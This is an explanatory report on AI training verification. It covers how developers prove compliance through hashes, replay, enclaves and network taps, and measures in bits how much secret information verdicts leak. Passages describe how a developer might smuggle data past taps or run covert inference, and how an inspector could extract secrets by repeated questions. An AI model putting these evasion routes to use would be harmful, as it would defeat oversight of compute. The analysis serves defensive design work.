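# How much confidential information leaks from privacy-preserving verification of AI training

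## How training can be checked without showing the model

Methods for privacy-preserving verification of AI training, most of them still proposals, are meant to let the developer of a model (the "prover" in technical papers) prove to an outside inspector (the "verifier") that the training followed agreed rules, without handing over the model. The inspector may be a domestic regulator or a rival government checking compliance with a treaty, and a developer facing a rival has obvious reasons to keep its model, data and code secret. The designs therefore release as little information as they can, ideally only a verdict of "pass" or "fail".

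Even a one-word result from a check can reveal confidential information, and so can the process that produced it. Leakage is how much an output improves an observer's knowledge of a secret, measured in bits. Where it can occur depends on what records a training run produces and what happens to them during a check.

### What a training run leaves behind

A large language model is a long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. The training program measures how badly the model predicts a batch of text (the loss), shifts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and moves on to the next batch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient example if one pretends that Meta had kept its published figures secret. It has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight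 per token, such a run takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. One copy of the weights, at two bytes each, fills 810 gigabytes.

After training, the developer has the final weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings (including the random seed that fixed the starting weights), and logs of how the loss fell. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), on which much later work builds, calls the data, settings and checkpoints together the training transcript.

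A transcript can serve as evidence because training is nearly deterministic. The same starting point, data, data order and code lead to almost the same weights, and there are so many possible sets of weights that nobody would produce a particular one by accident. If the inspector has a trustworthy trace of the weights that were on the chips, a transcript that leads to those weights is probably the true one.

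An inspector often wants to check that training stayed under a compute limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap training runs at a set number of operations. The inspector may also want to check that the training data included a certain collection or excluded, say, code for breaking into computers. Other claims concern the training procedure, such as the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning (training by reward), or the finished model's score on a test. Shavit also allows for combinations, for example that a model trained with more than X operations of reinforcement learning on coding must not score above Y on benchmark Z.

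These claims are all about a run the developer has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats undeclared runs as a separate problem. To rule them out, the inspector has to account for the developer's chips as well as its paperwork.

### One check from start to finish

Shavit's protocol begins during training, when a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) freezes the chip at random moments and copies out whatever part of the weights is in its memory. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just beforehand. The developer keeps the copy, and the inspector gets only a hash of it, which is a short string computed from the file with a public formula. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash.

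The developer saves the transcript and also reports hashes of the settings, each checkpoint, and the data points in sequence. These hashes are commitments, which are short values that fix data without showing it. If the developer later presents an altered checkpoint, its hash will not match the one reported. Commitments suit inspections well, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey from the University of Oxford. Once the developer has committed to everything, the inspector can choose a small fraction to open and gain assurance about the rest.

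The inspector visits each sampled chip, or has it shipped to a neutral site, then compares the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for tampering. If a run occupied a share q of the developer's chips, and each of those chips holds a trace of it with probability w, then n random inspections all miss the run with probability (1 − qw)ⁿ. A developer with 100,000 NVIDIA H100-class chips would need about 1,200 of them at full speed for a year to do a forbidden stretch of training as large as the example run, so q is 0.012. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which makes w about 0.95 after a month. About 200 inspections over the year would then have a one-in-ten chance of all missing the run.

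The inspector also picks stretches of the transcript between neighbouring checkpoints to test on a small cluster that both sides trust, which has no outside connection or permanent storage. The inspector brings the hashes and the developer brings the files. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, then performs a replay by loading one checkpoint and repeating the next k training steps with the recorded data and settings. Hardware noise makes the recomputed checkpoint differ slightly from the recorded one even when the transcript is accurate, so the cluster tests whether the distance between them is below a small tolerance ε.

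If the transcript passes its checks, the cluster tests whether the training followed the rule. It runs a verification program, which reads the secrets and computes the verdict. The program might add up the compute, scan a random part of the data, or run the final model on a benchmark. A failing verdict leads to an investigation.

Researchers have not settled how sound replay is against a determined cheat. A check is sound if it rejects false claims with high probability. Other researchers broke the replay scheme that Shavit started from, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added tests that caught every attack then in the literature, using as little as 1.3% of the original run's compute. The paper does not prove that a new attack would fail, and its tests assume an inspector who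 may see all the data and weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a newer system that keeps a chained log of hashes and replays random steps during training. In the paper's reference test, the system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19, on a model of about 2 billion weights, which is 1/200 the size of the example model.

### Three designs

Replay has to happen somewhere protected, such as Shavit's trusted cluster or an enclave, which is an area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In the procedure Baker and colleagues describe, both sides study the program beforehand, each supplies its data in encrypted form, and the hardware signs the result to confirm that the approved program produced it. The hardware's signed statement of which code it is running is called an attestation. Chips with these features are already on the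 market, but Baker and colleagues expect hackers to be able to defeat the current versions, and Shavit warns that anyone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. A developer has that access to chips in its own building, so Harack and colleagues want the sensitive computations to run in a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and watch continuously. They concede that it isn't yet clear whether anyone can build one.

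A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a shared building. It proves that a statement is true while revealing nothing beyond the statement and its public inputs, which are the values the checker must see, such as a commitment to the weights. The developer computes the proof on its own machines, and the inspector verifies it mathematically, without having to trust a chip. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. In 2023, Shavit ruled out such proofs for whole training runs but allowed them for small side questions, such as the distance between two hidden checkpoints. In 2026, Liu and Sharma still find them usually too slow, and cite a system that needs just under a second per training update for a model of 10 million weights. If the time grew only in proportion to model size, one update of the example model would take about eleven hours on the same hardware, and a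 training run has a great many updates.

A network tap is a device placed on the cables between groups of chips. It records hashes of all the data that pass, and the developer later has to produce matching data for analysis in a protected facility. The tap can be fairly simple hardware that both sides can take apart and inspect, whereas an advanced AI chip, with tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, cannot be inspected this way without being destroyed. Some versions of the tap would also work with chips already in service. Harack and colleagues think that developing such off-chip devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but they list many open questions about cost and scale. Traffic inside a tightly linked group of chips may be too heavy to record, so they suggest tapping only what enters and leaves the group. Replay or some other analysis is still needed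 to check whether the data obeyed a rule, because a hash shows only that the data have not changed.

### Two ways for a secret to get out

In all these designs, a secret can leak through the agreed output, which is the verdict, or through anything else the inspector can observe, such as how long the check took, how much power it drew, how many hashes the developer handed over, or what a flaw in the enclave exposes. Harack and colleagues mention, for example, that power readings taken a thousand times a second can carry data out of a chip even in its confidential mode.

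"Privacy-preserving" usually means protection only against this incidental kind of escape. The legal and policy publication Lawfare explains that one party runs agreed code on its private data and the other sees only the results. This is accurate, but it doesn't cover what the results themselves reveal. The definition of a zero-knowledge proof has the same gap, since it protects only information *beyond* the statement being proved. Suppose the inspector asks whether the example run stayed under 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and it passes. Next year's rule lowers the limit to 3.5 × 10²⁵, the inspector tests the same run again, and it fails. A rival who sees both results now knows that the secret figure is between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵, even though no file has left the building and every machine worked correctly.

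Researchers proposing these systems tend to overlook what the verdict itself reveals. Shavit concludes that a developer who follows the protocol has disclosed no sensitive information. That may well be true of the raw weights and data, but the verdict reveals something about them, and Shavit's procedure may also require the developer to disclose distances between checkpoints so that the inspector can decide where to look. Harack and colleagues write that an ideal system would in theory allow verification with no leakage, yet in their scheme the results become common knowledge between the two sides. Liu and Sharma are more precise in saying that their system keeps undeclared training data private except for the fact that it exists, which is the kind of information a verdict reveals. Baker and colleagues note in a footnote that a developer can ensure the inspector's tests return very little,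 perhaps only a pass or a fail, which leaves little room for extracting secrets. This seems right for one answer, but it is less reassuring when the inspector writes the tests, keeps them hidden and can run more.

### Proposals and practice in late 2026

Shavit's paper proposed a design and identified its unsolved problems, and most later work has done the same. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of verification, from features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, and noted that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attack. The Oxford survey, from the same month, rated rules on data-centre computation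 as not yet verifiable, but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. A crash programme covering a few key sites could be possible in roughly one year.

Political interest has grown since. A summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026 led to plans for government talks on AI safety, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access and verification among the concerns that could complicate the talks. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents verification technology as the way for the two countries to do this without naive trust. The latest major proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier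 AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came from the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026. It discusses verification by oversight, by proof and by infrastructure, and describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing.

Some parts of a verification system are already in use, such as the enclave features in commercial chips. The UK's AI Security Institute has also piloted confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined, as Baker and colleagues describe. That pilot tested a model's safety rather than proving how a developer trained it. Liu and Sharma's software works, and they have opened a public leaderboard for certified training runs, but it serves research on much smaller models.

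The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, says that existing rules in the EU, the US and China rely on audits and developers' own reports, and that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. In the newest American step, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of the published pledges mentions hash commitments, enclaves or proofs.

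## Listing the secrets and measuring them in bits

The first step in assessing leakage is to list what the developer wants to keep secret. For a training run, these secrets include the weights, the training data, the architecture (the model's internal dimensions), the optimiser settings (which control how far each training step shifts the weights), the data mixture, the total compute, the size of the chip cluster, and any unpublished ideas that improved the run. The developer should also note who would want each item and why, since a fact that is useless to a domestic regulator may be very valuable to a rival government.

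### Who would want what

The weights are the obvious target, because a thief with enough chips can run the model immediately. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, puts the investment behind frontier weights at hundreds of millions of dollars and names China and Russia as likely attackers of Western data centres. Training data would interest rival developers, who could copy how it was selected and cleaned. A copyright owner might only want to know whether the data includes a particular book.

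Knowing the architecture, optimiser settings and data mixture would save a competitor many experiments. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on the example model, explains how Meta chose the mixture. The team trained several small models on one candidate mixture, used them to predict how a large model would perform on it, and repeated this for other mixtures before testing a candidate on a larger model. The final mixture was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. A rival who learned just these four percentages could skip much of the search.

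Total compute and cluster size matter more to governments, which want to know how large a run the other side can carry out. Unpublished ideas are useful to almost anyone who trains models.

### Sizes in bits

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of n equally plausible values takes log₂ n bits. The table applies this to the example run.

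| Secret | Value in the example run | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 15.6 trillion tokens, vocabulary of 128,000 | 15.6 × 10¹² × log₂ 128,000 | about 265 trillion |
| Weights | 405 billion numbers, 16 bits each | 405 × 10⁹ × 16 | about 6.5 trillion |
| An algorithmic idea | ten short lines of code (invented example) | 10 lines × 40 characters × 8 bits | 3,200 |
| Architecture | 126 layers and seven other choices | 7.6 + 5 + 7 + 8 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 2 | about 41 |
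| Optimiser settings | learning rate and batch size over time | 5.2 + 4 + 5 + 2 + 3 + 10 + 10 | about 39 |
| Data mixture | 50 / 25 / 17 / 8 | log₂ 176,851 (ways to split 100 points four ways) | 17.4 |
| Total compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | log₂ 270 (two digits, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷) | 8.1 |
| Cluster size | 16,384 chips | log₂ 128 (multiples of 1,024) | 7 |
| A yes/no fact | whether the training text kept its markdown formatting | log₂ 2 | 1 |

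The architecture's layer count has 200 plausible values, so it takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. The model's main width (16,384) is one of 32 plausible multiples of 1,024, which takes 5 bits, and a second width inside each layer (53,248) is one of 128, which takes 7. The vocabulary size, measured in thousands up to 256,000, takes 8 bits. Two counts that describe the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, take 4 and 3 bits. A setting for word positions takes 4 bits, and the choice among four common activation functions takes 2.

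The optimiser row starts with the peak learning rate, which sets the size of the largest steps. One nonzero digit and four possible powers of ten give 36 options, or 5.2 bits. The length of the warm-up takes 4 bits, the length of the later decay takes 5, and the depth of that decay takes 2. The first batch size takes 3 bits. Meta doubled the batch size twice during training, and specifying when each doubling happened to one part in a thousand takes 10 bits.

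These ranges are guesses about what an informed outsider would find plausible. They can be rough, because doubling a range adds only one bit. The two largest figures are upper bounds. Text is predictable, so the data would compress to a fraction of its size, and an observer who already had an earlier version of the model would need only the differences.

Suppose the two sides agree that all the checks together may reveal at most 100 bits. That is enough for only six of the 405 billion weights, so the weights are safe. But the architecture, optimiser settings and data mixture add up to about 97 bits, so an inspector who could choose what to learn could learn all three. This is the worst case, since an ordinary verdict about compute reveals little about the number of layers. Still, a cap on the total protects only secrets much larger than the cap. To protect smaller ones, the developer has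 to control which information the checks reveal.

### Secrets that give each other away

Some items in the inventory can be calculated from others. Training compute is about six operations per weight per token, so anyone who knows two of compute, number of weights and number of tokens can work out the third. If the example developer disclosed its compute and its number of weights, a reader could calculate the token count as 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 405 × 10⁹), or 15.6 trillion. The number of weights can itself be calculated from the dimensions in the architecture row, which multiply out to about 406 billion.

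The compute figure alone can give a rival a good estimate of a model's size and token count. Developers fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict the best model size for a given amount of compute. Meta's formula suggested 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens for its budget, and Meta used 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. A rival with a similar formula who learned the 8-bit compute figure would have been within about 1% on the weights and 6% on the tokens. The estimate would have been much worse for Meta's smaller models, which the company deliberately trained for longer than the formula recommends. It would also be misleading for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists one with 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active. Compute and token count together would reveal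 only the 13 billion.

An inventory should record these links, because a developer who agrees to disclose one harmless-looking number may be disclosing two or three.

### Why a small secret can be worth a lot

The number of bits measures how long the answer is, but not what it cost to find or what a rival could do with it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million may be only a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*.

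RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough treatment of such secrets. It defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. The definition excludes weights, raw data and public general knowledge. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months because of algorithmic improvements.

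A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before it was published could have used it to make each of their later models more useful. The thief does need chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit. This is a greater obstacle for a criminal gang than for an inspector under a treaty between the United States and China, who would work for a government with access to all three.

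The RAND team found no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Nearly all current language models depend on the attention mechanism, for example, yet it is compact enough that participants in RAND's expert workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call. Weights, by contrast, run to terabytes, and IAPS observes that nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation.

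A secret's value also depends on who learns it. Meta tried ending a model's training with practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. This improved the 8-billion-weight model's results by 24% on one benchmark and 6.4% on the other, but hardly helped the 405-billion-weight model. Whether a developer does this is a single bit, which is worth something to a company building small models but almost nothing to one building large ones. RAND doesn't estimate the damage from losing a particular insight, so the developer has to judge that for each item.

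### How much leakage is tolerable

In June 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It proposes a protected environment where the inspector's hardware processes the developer's weights, training data and customer data. Cankaya holds that because the inspector controls programmable devices inside this environment, even a leak of fewer than ten bits can be consequential, and practically no leakage to the inspector is tolerable.

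The same proposal allows far more data to flow the other way, between the developer and its own monitored chips. The risk here is that the developer will smuggle data past the network taps to run undeclared work. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues for tolerating a few kilobits per second, because blocking everything would cost far more. At 5 kilobits per second, moving the weights of a 70-billion-weight model (at 8 bits each) would take more than three years, and moving those of the example model would take 41 years.

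At the same speed, the 41 bits of architecture would take about 8 milliseconds to send. This is the best argument for treating the two directions differently. A developer hiding a large training run has to move a lot of data for a long time, and getting caught once may ruin the plan. An inspector trying to steal a small secret needs very little data, and the developer can't take the secret back once it has leaked.

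The harm from a leak depends on the size of the secret. Eight bits are half of one weight, so if the weights were the developer's only secret, leaking thousands of bits to the inspector would do little harm. Cankaya's strictness makes sense because some secrets are small, such as the layer count, the cluster size, or whether a certain customer used the model for a certain purpose. The proposal can't quite reduce leakage to zero, because a malicious device can deliberately cause a fault, and whether a fault occurred reveals one bit to the inspector. Eight opportunities to cause a fault would be enough to transmit the layer count. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, but leaves open what leakage budget would be acceptable.

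MIRI's argument for the tolerance in the other direction works well for moving weights and for training spread over several groups of chips, but less well if a hidden model is already running inside one group and only its answers have to get out. At 17 bits per token, 5 kilobits per second carries about 25 million tokens a day. MIRI calls such rates borderline useless for covert inference (running a model to get answers) when it is distributed across machines, especially if inspectors also wipe the chips' memory periodically. That seems plausible if the model has to be split up, but less so if it fits inside one group. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* addresses this risk more directly, by limiting how much of a data centre's output could come from anything other than permitted work.

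### What the inspector already knows

One objection to counting single bits is that many of these facts are public or easy to guess. Meta published nearly every figure in the table. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders can partly infer a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response times, and that some innovations stay exclusive for only weeks. The experts they consulted also considered employees talking too freely a major risk. It hardly seems worth redesigning an inspection to hide a secret that rivals will learn anyway.

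For facts that really are public, this is right, and the developer should cross them off the list. Most of the others are only partly known, and there prior knowledge changes the arithmetic. If an observer gives a fact probability p and then learns that it is true, the observer gains log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose the inspector is already 90% sure that the developer used a certain technique. Confirmation is worth log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, while finding out that the developer did not use it is worth 3.3 bits. Averaged over the two possible answers, the question yields 0.47 bits instead of the full bit in the table. (Later calculations use more formal measures of leakage.)

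An informed guess can reduce how much of the layer count is secret. The model has 126 layers because Meta spread it over 16 stages of chips and removed one layer each from the first and last stages to balance the load. An outsider who knew about this practice would try 16 × 8 − 2 early. If that outsider had narrowed 200 candidates down to four, 2 bits would remain secret.

So prior knowledge reduces how much a leak can reveal, but it also means that fewer leaked bits are enough to complete the secret. A 5-bit limit would keep a complete stranger from learning the exact layer count with certainty, but it would not stop this outsider. Confirmation can also matter more than the number of bits suggests. A rival may hesitate to spend $100 million on a technique it has only heard rumours about, and a verdict from a check that both sides designed to be trustworthy is much better evidence. The developer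 should therefore measure each secret by what the best-informed observer who might see the results still doesn't know. In a treaty, that observer is probably an intelligence service.

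## Counting what one verdict can reveal

Researchers who study leakage treat a check as a channel, a table with a row for each possible value x of the secret and a column for each possible output y. Each entry, written p(y|x), is the probability of output y if the secret is x. The observer starts with a prior, a probability p(x) for each value, and updates these probabilities after seeing the output. A deterministic check always gives the same output for the same secret, so its table contains only zeros and ones.

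Suppose the inspector asks whether the example run used fewer than 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The secret is the two-digit compute figure, which has 270 possible values between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, so the table has 270 rows and two columns. Of these values, 120 lead to a pass and 150 to a fail.

### Average leakage, one-try guessing and capacity

Shannon leakage, or mutual information, is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), and the leakage is

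I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, after the observer sees the output. For a deterministic program this equals the entropy of the output alone, as lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) derive, so an analyst needs only the probabilities of a pass and a fail. If all 270 values are equally likely, these are 0.44 and 0.56, and the leakage is 0.99 bits.

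Min-entropy leakage measures how much a check helps an adversary who gets one guess at the secret. Before the check, the best guess succeeds with probability V = max p(x). After the check, the average chance of success is V′ = Σ_y max_x p(x)p(y|x), and the leakage is log₂(V′/V). In the compute example, the adversary starts with a chance of 1/270. A pass leaves 120 candidates and a fail leaves 150, so the average chance afterwards is (120/270 × 1/120) + (150/270 × 1/150), or 2/270. The chance doubles, so the leakage is one bit.

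Both measures depend on the prior, and a developer rarely knows what a foreign intelligence service believes. Capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest leakage over all possible priors. For min-entropy leakage, the formula is

capacity = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x).

The min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column. If a deterministic check has n possible outputs, the largest entry in each column is 1, so the sum is n and the capacity is log₂ n. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014), in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, add that the min-capacity is never smaller than the Shannon capacity, and that the two are equal for deterministic checks. The developer can therefore find the capacity of a deterministic check by counting its possible outputs, and a pass-or-fail verdict has a capacity of one bit.

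### A check that almost every run passes

Suppose an observer considers 1,000 data mixtures equally plausible, and ten of them would break a rule. A pass then has probability 0.99.

| Verdict | Probability | Mixtures left | Chance of guessing the right one | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.99 | 990 | 1 in 990 | 0.0145 bits |
| Fail | 0.01 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 6.64 bits |

The Shannon leakage is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. This average is low even though a failed run gives the observer 6.6 bits and leaves only ten mixtures to consider. The min-entropy leakage is one bit, because the average chance of a correct guess doubles from 0.001 to 0.002.

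A fail can deliver 6.6 bits through a check with a capacity of one bit because capacity limits an average over the verdicts, and 99 times in 100 this observer learns almost nothing. Large leaks have to be rare. An output worth s bits or more has probability at most 2⁻ˢ, so if there are n possible outputs, the chance of getting any such output is at most n/2ˢ. (This assumes that the observer's prior is accurate.)

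Average leakage is misleading when the observer sees only one output or a few. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) explains that mutual information, which is an average, suits engineers who use a communication line many times. The paper repeats Geoffrey Smith's example of a system that leaks the whole secret one time in eight. If the secret is a 256-bit encryption key, the average leakage is only 32 bits, even though an attacker gets the whole key an eighth of the time. The min-entropy leakage is about 253 bits, which describes the danger much better.

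A hostile inspector could do something similar on a smaller scale by asking whether the example model has exactly 126 layers. If 200 layer counts are equally plausible, the answer leaks 0.045 bits on average, but a yes reveals the exact count, which is 7.6 bits. The average is useful for comparing two designs that a regulator will use on hundreds of developers. A single developer facing a rival should use the capacity instead, and also work out how much the least likely verdict would reveal.

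A developer may also want to keep a running total of leakage during an inspection, based on the actual verdicts. The obvious method is to subtract the observer's entropy after each verdict from the entropy before it. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) shows how this goes wrong. In one example, the secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. A program reveals whether the secret is 00. If it is not, the observer's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, because the observer was nearly certain of 00 and now has two equally likely values to choose between. The subtraction gives a leakage of −0.33 bits, so the running total would fall even though the observer has just learned the first digit.

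Their solution is to judge the observer's old belief by the possibilities that remain after the output. The old belief gave each of the two surviving values a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits of uncertainty. After the output, 1 bit is left, so the leakage is 3 bits. For a deterministic check, this equals log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the observer had given to the verdict, so a running total can use that simpler formula.

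### Several verdicts about one secret

*On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) shows that two outputs about the same secret, such as the verdicts of two checks, have a joint capacity no larger than the sum of their individual capacities. The same holds for Shannon leakage under any given prior. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts therefore have a joint capacity of at most ten bits.

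The sum is only an upper limit. The example at the start of this report used two compute limits, 4 × 10²⁵ and then 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A run that fails the looser limit must also fail the stricter one, so only three combinations of verdicts are possible, and the joint capacity is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If all 270 compute figures are equally likely, the average leakage is 1.10 bits. The example run passes the first test and fails the second, which is the least likely combination. That combination leaves only five possible values, from 3.5 to 3.9 × 10²⁵, and so reveals 5.8 of the secret's 8.1 bits.

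Kawamoto and colleagues' result assumes that the outputs are independent once the secret is fixed. Deterministic checks always meet this condition, but checks that use random numbers may not. Suppose one output is the secret verdict, reversed if a fair coin lands heads, and another output is the coin toss. Each output alone has a capacity of zero, but together they reveal the verdict.

Adding up min-entropy leakages calculated for one particular prior is also unsafe. In an example from Alvim and colleagues, a medical test is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. But if the patient takes the test twice, with independent errors, the best guess after two positive results is "cancer", so the combined leakage is slightly above zero. Kawamoto and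 colleagues correct for this with an extra term, the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest prior probabilities. Here the term is almost 7 bits, far more than the one-bit secret contains. Adding capacities is simpler and gives a limit of 1.74 bits (0.87 per test).

Capacities can also greatly overstate the leakage. In one of Kawamoto and colleagues' examples, ten noisy outputs about a secret with three possible values leak 0.13 bits, while the capacities add up to 4.1 bits. The overestimate is usually worth accepting for a developer who cannot rely on any particular prior.

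Mestel proves that, for a deterministic system, the limit holds even if the inspector chooses each question after hearing the previous answers. The capacity is the logarithm of the largest number of different output sequences that the inspector could see while following a single strategy. With k pass-or-fail questions there are at most 2ᵏ sequences, so the capacity is at most k bits whatever strategy the inspector follows. Adaptive choice still helps the inspector use those bits to learn the most useful facts, which is why attacks by repeated questions work.

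### When parts of a secret differ in value

Min-entropy leakage counts only an exact guess of the whole secret, but a rival might be happy to know the data mixture roughly, or to get it right within five attempts. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced g-leakage for such cases. The analyst writes down a gain function g(w, x), which is the benefit to the adversary of making guess w when the secret is x. A correct guess of the data mixture might be worth 1, for instance, and a correct guess of the cluster size 0.1. The adversary's best expected gain before the check is

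V_g = max_w Σ_x p(x)g(w, x).

The g-leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which the check increases this gain, averaged over the outputs.

A developer usually doesn't know a rival's gain function any better than the rival's prior. But min-capacity is an upper bound on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function without negative values. Specialists call this the Miracle Theorem. It holds because, for any output y, the entry p(y|x) is never larger than the maximum of its column, so the part of the expected gain that comes from y is at most that maximum times the best expected gain available before the check. Adding up the column maxima gives the sum inside the capacity formula. A single pass-or-fail verdict can therefore at most double anyone's expected gain, whatever they want to know. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes min-capacity as the most robust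 estimate of leakage and says that some combination of prior and gain function always reaches it. The cancer test leaks its full capacity of 0.87 bits, instead of zero, to someone who values a correct "cancer" 124 times as highly as a correct "no cancer".

The bound also covers secrets that the check does not examine. Alvim and colleagues (2014) prove that a channel's capacity limits what it reveals about any correlated secret, even if someone discovers the correlation later. A one-bit verdict on compute can therefore at most double a rival's chance of guessing the number of weights, even if the rival has an excellent scaling law.

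But the theorem limits a ratio, and leaks with the same ratio can do very different amounts of damage. In an example from the 2014 paper, a database holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a program reveals one user's password. The chance of guessing the entire database rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which hardly matters. The chance of guessing at least one user's password, when the adversary can pick the user, rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both increases count as 10 bits of leakage. Alvim and colleagues suggest also calculating the difference between the adversary's gains before and after the leak, particularly when the gain is money.

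The restriction on negative gains matters because industrial secrets often guide investments that can lose money. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that an unpublished training technique works. Adopting it would earn $100 million if it works and lose $100 million if it doesn't. The expected loss is $20 million, so the rival does nothing and gains nothing. If a one-bit verdict reveals whether the technique works, the rival can invest if it does and do nothing if it doesn't, which raises the expected gain from zero to $40 million. No finite factor turns zero into $40 million, so the theorem gives no protection here. The developer has to estimate the value of such a secret directly.

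These bounds apply only to the outputs in the table. If the inspector can also see how long the check took, each column should represent a pair of verdict and running time, and there may be far more than two columns.

### Agentic Witnessing and its 80 bits

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) uses this kind of counting to limit an audit by a language model. Rowstron, who works at the British government research agency ARIA, wanted to check loosely defined claims about private files, such as whether a codebase implements the method in a published paper. Such claims are not the exact mathematical statements that zero-knowledge proofs handle well.

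The system has three software agents. The developer's agent holds the files and lets the auditor list, read and search them. The auditor is a language model agent in an enclave, running published code that both sides can inspect. It keeps no memory between sessions. The inspector's agent breaks a broad question into true-or-false questions, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else, so the inspector gets no explanation.

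Before a session, the developer signs a ticket that caps the number of questions, typically at 40, and the number of file requests the auditor may make per question. The developer also commits to a hash of every file, so nobody can alter a file during the audit. The developer's agent and the auditor both sign a running hash of their exchanges, and the full log stays encrypted under the developer's key.

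An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the answers to 40 questions carry at most 80. Rowstron states this as a limit on mutual information, but the stronger limit of 80 bits on min-capacity also holds, because there are at most 4⁴⁰ sequences of answers. The Miracle Theorem therefore applies. This is true even though a language model may answer the same question differently on another day, because randomness in the answers cannot raise the sum of the column maxima above the number of columns.

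Rowstron tested a prototype on 21 public code repositories from computer science papers, treating the code as private. The inspector's agent had five broad questions to answer, the first two being whether the code implemented the paper and whether the results seemed to come from the code. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. The agent judged that 18 repositories implemented their papers, two did so partly and one did not, and a human inspection supported the last three judgments. When Rowstron supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper, the agent answered "no" to both questions for all 21 repositories. The other three questions were more subjective and were not about the paper, but by Rowstron's count 18 of their 63 answers changed when the paper did. A coding assistant with full access to the files agreed with every original answer to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the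 original answers to the other three.

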